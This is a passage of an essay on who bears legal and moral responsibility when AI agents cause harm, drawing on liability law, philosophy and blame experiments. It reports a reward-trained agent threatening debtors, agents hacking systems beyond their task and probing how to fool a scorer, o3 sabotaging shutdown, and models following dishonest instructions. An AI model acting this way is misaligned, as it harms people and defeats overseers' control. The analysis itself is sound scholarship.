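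Responsibility for the threats depends more on who trained the model to make them than on who published the weights. If the debt collector's developer published the version that makes threats in 11% of conversations, the developer's choices at the first two layers would be the same as before. If the developer published the 2% version and the collection company then trained that copy on its own recovery figures until the rate reached 11%, the company would be responsible for the increase. AB 316 covers the company in both cases, as someone who modified or used the AI.

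Publishing a model limits later oversight, because the publisher can't see what the copies do or switch them off. It could warn users about the threats it knows of, but a warning may not survive several rounds of copying. A cloud company may also run the model for the business that uses it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes the law professor Anat Lior, who thinks that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

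Harvard researchers Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain compare freely copied, low-risk models to foxes in medieval England, which nobody owned but people tolerated. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, reports that under their approach a creator could still be liable for deliberately sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness. The EU's revised product liability directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A debtor harmed by such a model would therefore usually have to seek compensation from the company that ran it, and if that company is insolvent, the debtor may have nobody else to claim against.

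### What users do when they set a goal

Users choose what to ask an AI agent to do, although they don't choose the reward signal used to train it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies of how this choice affects honesty, with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people reported die rolls and were paid more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.

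Other participants had a machine report the rolls. Some had to write rules stating what the machine should report for each roll, and about 75% of them stayed honest. Others set a dial between accuracy and profit, without saying how the machine should make the profit, and only 12–16% of them stayed honest. People seem to find it easier to ask for a result that requires cheating than to tell the machine how to cheat.

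Köbis and colleagues also let people give instructions in ordinary language. Language models were much more likely than human helpers to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit bans on cheating in the particular task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

Setting a goal does not by itself make a user responsible for whatever the agent does to reach it. In the die-roll task, lying was the only way to increase the profit, so anyone who turned the dial towards profit was asking for lies. But a clerk who tells a debt-collection agent to recover more money may be hoping for better payment plans. Her instruction is evidence against her only if she knew, or had good reason to suspect, that the agent was likely to use threats.

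Real requests often fall between the clearly innocent and the clearly blameworthy. Axios reports that a user in Australia asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. He may have been hoping for a cancellation. If he had known that his agent broke into systems when blocked, his request would look much worse.

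The experiments also suggest that if a deployer gives its clerks a dial marked "recover more" and no way to see or forbid particular tactics, it should expect some of them to turn the dial up without asking questions. Requiring clerks to choose rules, or showing them sample messages first, would make it harder for them to ignore how the agent recovers money. Developers may face the same temptation, since a reward for money recovered also specifies a result without specifying the method. However, the experiments didn't test people who design rewards.

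### Blame for the nearest human

A user may also get more blame than her control over the agent justifies. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Much of the criticism focused on the pilots' errors, but Elish points out that automation had also left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, which they then had to do at the hardest moment.

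In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, and investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a marked crossing, and that the company had disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

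Vasquez was partly to blame, but she had no part in designing the software or disabling the brakes. A collection company could put a clerk in a similar position by making her approve every message its agent sends. If she had to approve 960 messages in an eight-hour day, she would have 30 seconds for each. She would probably miss some threats, and the records would show that she had approved them. The company could then ask the jury to raise her share from 10% to 30% and cut its own from 30% to 10%. Under several liability, that would save the company $200,000, and if she couldn't pay, the debtors wouldn't receive that money.

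Hilbert's framework doesn't fully guard against this, because his table assigns later oversight to users and operators and leaves out the developer, which may have far better tools for it. It would be fairer to base the clerk's share of the blame on what she could see, how much time she had, and whether she could have stopped the agent without losing her job. On that basis, a clerk who ignored calls from frightened debtors deserves some blame, while one who missed a threat among 960 messages deserves little or none.

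## Where concepts made for human agents do not fit

A debtor can sue the clerk, the collection company or the developer, but not the agent that wrote the threat. If a human debt collector had written it, most people would think he deserved blame. They would assume that the man they blame is the same man who wrote the threat, that he knew it was wrong to frighten people with lies, and that he could have sent an honest message instead. They would also assume that his willingness to lie is part of a character he helped to form, and that blaming or punishing him may change what he does next. These assumptions fit agents trained with rewards badly, which matters more for blaming an agent than for making somebody pay.

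### Counting agents

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends a group of cheap open models to examine the router. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap models no longer exist, and no company admits to running the agent that approved the connection. It is hard to say which agent was responsible, or even how many agents were involved.

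Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects what an AI agent did to the person or company behind it, from "thick" identification, which sorts agents into lasting units with coherent goals so that a court could penalise the right one.

Without thin identification, a victim has nobody to sue. If OpenAI hadn't recognised the July attackers as its own agents, Hugging Face might still not know whom to ask for compensation.

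Thick identification is much harder. About 700 agents joined the attack, nearly all of them running on the same model. The attackers could be counted as 700 runs, two models, or one group that shared messages and a plan. People can be counted by their bodies, but Arbel and colleagues explain why no similar method works for agents. Agents act in swarms, and agents from different companies can cooperate closely. A developer can replace an agent's parameters, instructions and memory piece by piece. Some agents exist only for one small task, and a copy may inherit all or only part of the original's memory. Nobody can yet read an agent's goals reliably from its parameters.

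Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals, and they explain why with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna may even confess to Betty's crimes, and a court would have to punish both to deter either. Similarly, switching off one run of a model won't deter the others if they share a goal and can keep pursuing it without that run.

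Arbel and colleagues infer from an experiment by the group Palisade Research that some models extend "self-interested concern" to their copies. Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held the only copy of them. But this warning may just have reminded the models of stories about machines fighting to survive, so it would be risky to base a legal rule on the result.

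None of this affects compensation much when one company runs all the agents. OpenAI would owe Hugging Face the same damages whether a court counted one attacker or 700. Thick identification matters only if a court wants to penalise the agents themselves.

### A company run by agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An agent could act for an A-corp only by using a secure digital key, and could issue limited keys to other agents, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. A public registry would record each A-corp's owner, so a victim could trace an agent's actions to a person.

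The proposal is meant to solve thick identification without counting agents. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, and agents would hold both through A-corps. An agent in charge of an A-corp would therefore have a reason to share its keys only with agents that have the same goals, since others might waste the assets or incur damages. A-corps that shared their keys carelessly would tend to run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents and to avoid harming people, because damages would reduce their resources.

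Limited liability is a problem for this plan. Arbel and colleagues would generally let an A-corp's owner lose no more than the amount invested in it. Suppose the collection company runs its agent through an A-corp with $100,000. The 11,000 debtors who received threats lost $5.5 million in total, but they would get about $9 each. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay if they underfund a company, and that a developer would still be liable for its own negligence. But the debtors would then again have to prove what a person did wrong.

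An owner could also withdraw the A-corp's money, which would leave its agents with little to protect. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that owners of successful A-corps might choose to pay their agents by letting them spend some of the assets on their own goals.

A registry would not have identified the agents that attacked Hugging Face either. Arbel and colleagues want registration to be compulsory for agents that take significant actions in the economy, and want businesses to check an agent's credentials before dealing with it. That would help a bank that receives a loan application from an agent, but an agent that breaks in through a software flaw doesn't have to show anyone its credentials.

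Others may worry that an agent could behave well until it had enough money and power to turn against people. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, and that an agent doing well from lawful trade would have more to lose. They also consider the danger that A-corps could come to control much of the economy. They argue that the profits from automation have to go somewhere, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. This is a better answer to inequality than to the loss of human control, because very rich entities can influence the governments that tax them.

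### Knowledge, choice and character

Since *M'Naghten's Case* in 1843, English courts have excused defendants whose mental illness prevented them from knowing what they were doing or that it was wrong. Many of the Hugging Face attackers could hardly have used this excuse, because they wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. But an agent can recognise a rule without understanding why it matters. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) cites the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that someone can have a moral code without being a full moral agent if they don't understand what it means to cause another person distress.

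A language model can describe a frightened debtor's feelings in detail, and people disagree about whether it understands them. A court could find a developer careless without settling this question. If an agent writes that an attack is out of bounds, a monitor reading its reasoning can alert someone. The agents' apparent awareness is therefore useful evidence against OpenAI, which had such monitors but left them off.

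It is also unclear what being able to do otherwise would mean for an agent. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent that joined the attack might have refused on another run. But chance alone doesn't make an agent responsible, since a die could also have landed differently. A better test is whether the agent would have acted differently if given a good reason. By that test, many of the agents probably could have done otherwise, because OpenAI's ordinary product instructions and software made such attacks much rarer in later experiments. However, it was OpenAI that could have supplied those instructions.

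The philosopher Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, a brutal dictator's son who grows up to share his father's values and has people tortured on a whim. JoJo does what he wants and approves of his own desires, but Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see what is wrong with those desires. A developer has even more influence over its agent than the dictator had over JoJo, since the developer chooses the examples the agent learns from and scores what the agent does.

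Arbel and colleagues say that agents have goals of their own. An agent's goals come from its training text, two kinds of reward training, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the agent's surroundings. The resulting goals don't exactly match what anyone intended, which is a good reason to think that no person chose them, but it doesn't follow that the agent chose them.

People also gain responsibility for their characters over time. An adult can notice that she is cruel and try to change, and at some point her parents stop being answerable for her. The debt collector's parameters stay the same after release unless a company retrains it, so it could still be threatening 11% of debtors in its tenth year. The agent doesn't acquire responsibility with age, though a deployer that retrains it can take over some of the developer's.

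### Punishing something that can be retrained

Retribution means making a wrongdoer suffer some hardship because he deserves it. A low score in training changes an agent's behaviour, but nobody has shown that the agent suffers from it.

Even if agents could suffer, it would be hard to find the one that deserved to. A man who committed assaults and then took a drug that made him gentle would still be the same man, and some people would say that he should go to prison. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were runs of a shared OpenAI research model, and those runs have ended. If OpenAI retrains the model until it no longer attacks outsiders, the model will have changed too, and it isn't clear what would be left to punish. The retraining would also affect the model behind the few agents that refused to take part.

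Preventing further harm is simpler, because a company can switch an agent off or retrain it, and a court or regulator can order this without finding the agent guilty. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

The main dispute is about deterrence. Arbel and colleagues imagine a case in which a Walmart employee commits murder and only Walmart can be held liable. This would be absurd because the employee knows his own plans and can prevent the murder simply by not committing it. AI agents also make many decisions that no human sees. They already adapt to obstacles and costs, so Arbel and colleagues expect them to adapt to fines and damages too, even if nobody has trained them to respect the law. A penalty could deter agents that feel no fear, as long as it made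 their goals harder to reach.

Arbel and colleagues contrast this with the view of the law professor Jack Balkin, who wrote in 2015 that the "key question for law" is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. If he is right, the law should deter people and companies and leave it to them to make their agents behave.

Financial penalties could deter some versions of the debt collector. Suppose it runs an A-corp and expects to recover $130 with a threat or $100 with an honest message. If 5% of threatened debtors sue and win $500 each, a threat costs an average of $25 in damages and still nets $105. If 10% win, it costs $50 and nets only $80, so an agent that takes expected damages into account will switch to honest messages. An agent that has learned to threaten anyone who hesitates will keep making threats however large the penalty.

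The same fine would work on the collection company, which could then buy a better agent or tell this one to stop. There is little reason to fine the agent instead when the company knows about the risk. Arbel and colleagues have a stronger case when nobody at the company has foreseen the risk, because an agent that weighs legal penalties itself could still avoid it.

It is uncertain whether agents weigh penalties this way. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. But a penalty that affects a model's behavior in a simulation may not enter its reasoning during a long task. In Järviniemi and colleagues' much larger experiment, how often models misbehaved depended only slightly on whether the misconduct would succeed.

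The Hugging Face attackers may have responded to the threat of detection by trying to evade it. They already had the flags they needed, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, and many attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool that check. This suggests that penalties could teach agents to hide what they do, especially if they are often caught only when they hide it badly. It doesn't prove that agents can't be deterred, since people also commit further crimes to cover up earlier ones.

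In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professors Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch discuss whether to convict AI systems for harms that look like crimes but for which no human is criminally responsible. They argue that convicting the AI could express society's condemnation and deter its developers and owners, who would lose something valuable, and that courts could attribute guilty minds to AI much as they do to corporations. But they conclude that modest changes to the criminal law for people and expanded civil liability would be better. This seems right, particularly because much of the deterrence they describe works through people, whom a court can penalise directly.

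### The responsibility gap

If an agent can't deserve punishment, perhaps nobody does. Andreas Matthias made this argument about learning machines in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow made a similar one about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). It can be put like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can control it and foresee what it will do.
2. When a machine learns its own behaviour, its makers and users lose that control and foresight.
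3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. So when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it didn't choose this target. Sparrow thinks punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. He concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons, since a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths.

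Someone who has no control when harm happens can still be responsible because of how he lost it. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and then drive. Developers likewise choose to let a machine learn its own behaviour, and deployers choose to use it. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Stuart and Kneer cite, argues that a user is responsible for what an AI causes if he knowingly took the risk. This argument applies less well to a clerk who reasonably trusted the company's agent, because he didn't knowingly give up control.

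Courts ask only whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, so the claim about foresight requires too much detail. Lying was an obvious result of rewarding the debt-collecting agent only for the money it collected.

The first premise is more plausible for blame than for compensation. A careful tiger owner has to pay for injuries his tiger causes, even if no one blames him. If a legislature made developers liable in the same way, there would be no gap in liability for compensation.

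These replies leave a much smaller gap than Matthias and Sparrow describe. What remains is harm of a kind that careful people could not have foreseen and could not have prevented with reasonable effort. The Hugging Face intrusion falls outside this gap because OpenAI had received warnings. The separate gap in hacking law comes from the wording of the statute, which legislators could change.

Contract law can leave a similar gap. Under German law, for example, a software agent can't itself be liable for breaking a contract. If the operator shows that it broke none of its own obligations, the other party bears the loss (Waltermann 2021, *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*).

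A harm without a culprit isn't always a problem. Earthquake victims can receive help even though nobody is to blame. But people hurt by something that seems to act on purpose may want someone punished, even when nobody is to blame. John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap" and has warned that it could lead people to blame a scapegoat. A clerk whose name is on 960 approved messages would be a likely scapegoat.

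### Legal responsibility without human traits

Some writers say that AI agents not only don't deserve blame but can't be legally responsible at all. They argue that responsibility requires traits AI lacks, such as consciousness, free will or the ability to deliberate. Waltermann replies that people make the law and can attach legal responsibility to anything they like, as they have with companies.

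American courts allow a claimant to sue a ship. The court can seize and sell the ship to pay for the damage it did, though nobody thinks the ship is guilty. But this works because the ship is worth money, and an AI agent usually owns nothing that could pay for the damage.

Whether the law *should* hold AI responsible is harder to answer. Waltermann rejects the view that only "real" agents should be responsible, and draws on philosophy and the cognitive sciences to argue that real agency doesn't exist, even in human beings. We feel that our desires and decisions cause what we do, but in Waltermann's view this feeling doesn't establish a fact that the law must follow. Even if that is true, people still differ from software in ways that matter for punishment, since they suffer in prison, remember why they are there, and can't be copied.

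Waltermann also argues that holding an AI responsible need not let companies avoid responsibility, because the law can hold both responsible. California already prevents civil defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy for harm. But if the company is liable anyway and the agent has no money, the victim gains nothing by also suing the agent.

The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might eventually become "electronic persons" that have to make good the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the European Commission didn't adopt the idea. Gervais and Nay note that several American states already allow AI systems to run limited liability companies without continuous human oversight. They still oppose making AI systems legal persons, because attributing an agent's conduct to the people and companies behind it achieves the same practical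 result.

They seem right about cases like the Hugging Face intrusion, where a company can pay. Legal personhood for an agent would help a victim only if it came with money she couldn't otherwise claim, such as a compulsory fund for each agent. Legislators could require insurance for the same purpose without creating a new kind of legal person.

### Whom people blame

Sparrow thought that people would baulk at holding a machine morally responsible. Stuart and Kneer tested this with 513 Americans. Each participant read about a farm manager called Jarvis who used a new fertiliser that could pollute the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or an AI-driven robot. The versions also varied in whether Jarvis knew about the risk, and in whether many people fell ill or heavy rain prevented any harm. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the action was, how much blame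 Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis had known about the pollution and wanted it.

Participants judged the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Knowledge mattered most for blame, explaining about 22% of the variation after controlling for the other factors, compared with about 4% for the type of agent. Participants attributed knowledge and desire to the robot about as much as to the human and the company. They could also say that the robot only "knew" in quotation marks, or merely "had information", but they didn't prefer these weaker descriptions for it.

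This is weaker evidence about guilty minds than it first appears, because participants who said the robot knew about the risk had just read that "Jarvis knows this". The average rating for whether Jarvis wanted the pollution was also below the midpoint of the scale for every type of agent. Participants' refusal to use weaker descriptions is more informative, because the story hadn't told them which description to choose.

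The most surprising result was that people blamed the robot less when it did harm than when, by luck, it did none. When people fell ill, participants also blamed the robot less than they blamed the human or the company. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm makes people look for a human who can answer for it. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that people may want someone to make an example of, and that a robot can't serve this purpose because unplugging it in public wouldn't warn other robots. The drop in blame was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the risk, and not significant when it didn't, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

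People may judge an AI more harshly when they compare it with the person who used it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told roughly 160 people in Britain and America about an AI that hacked into bank accounts, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how much the AI and its user were to blame.

| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
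|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

The debt collector is most like the middle row, because people gave it the goal and it learned to use threats. Jurors in such a case may therefore blame the agent, the only party that can't pay. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story in another experiment, participants saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but their ratings of the AI didn't fall.

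According to Stuart and Kneer, previous research has found that the more people blame an AI system, the less they blame its owners, users and designers. They cite their companion study, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021), for the fear that this could let the responsible people escape blame.

Stuart and Kneer accept that experiments like these can't show that an agent deserves blame. Most people could be wrong about what goes on inside a language model. But the experiments are useful evidence of how juries may behave, and juries decide how much victims receive.

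In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 American mock jurors each read two cases in which generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI wasn't a legal person and couldn't bear any fault, and asked them to divide it again.

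In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave some of the fault to the AI. When they had to reassign it, some of it went to the victim or the user rather than the company in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI. The range is wide because there are several reasonable ways to calculate how the fault moved.

Shifting even a little fault to a victim can greatly reduce her compensation. Suppose a juror assigns 20% of the fault to the debt-collection agent, learns that jurors can't do this, and moves half of it to the debtor for paying without checking whether she could really be arrested. In most American states, her $500 award for negligence would fall by $50. In the few that still bar any claimant who was partly at fault, she would get nothing.

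Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI jointly and severally liable. That would protect the debtor if jurors moved the agent's share of the fault to a clerk who couldn't pay, but it wouldn't restore the $50, because courts still deduct the victim's own share.
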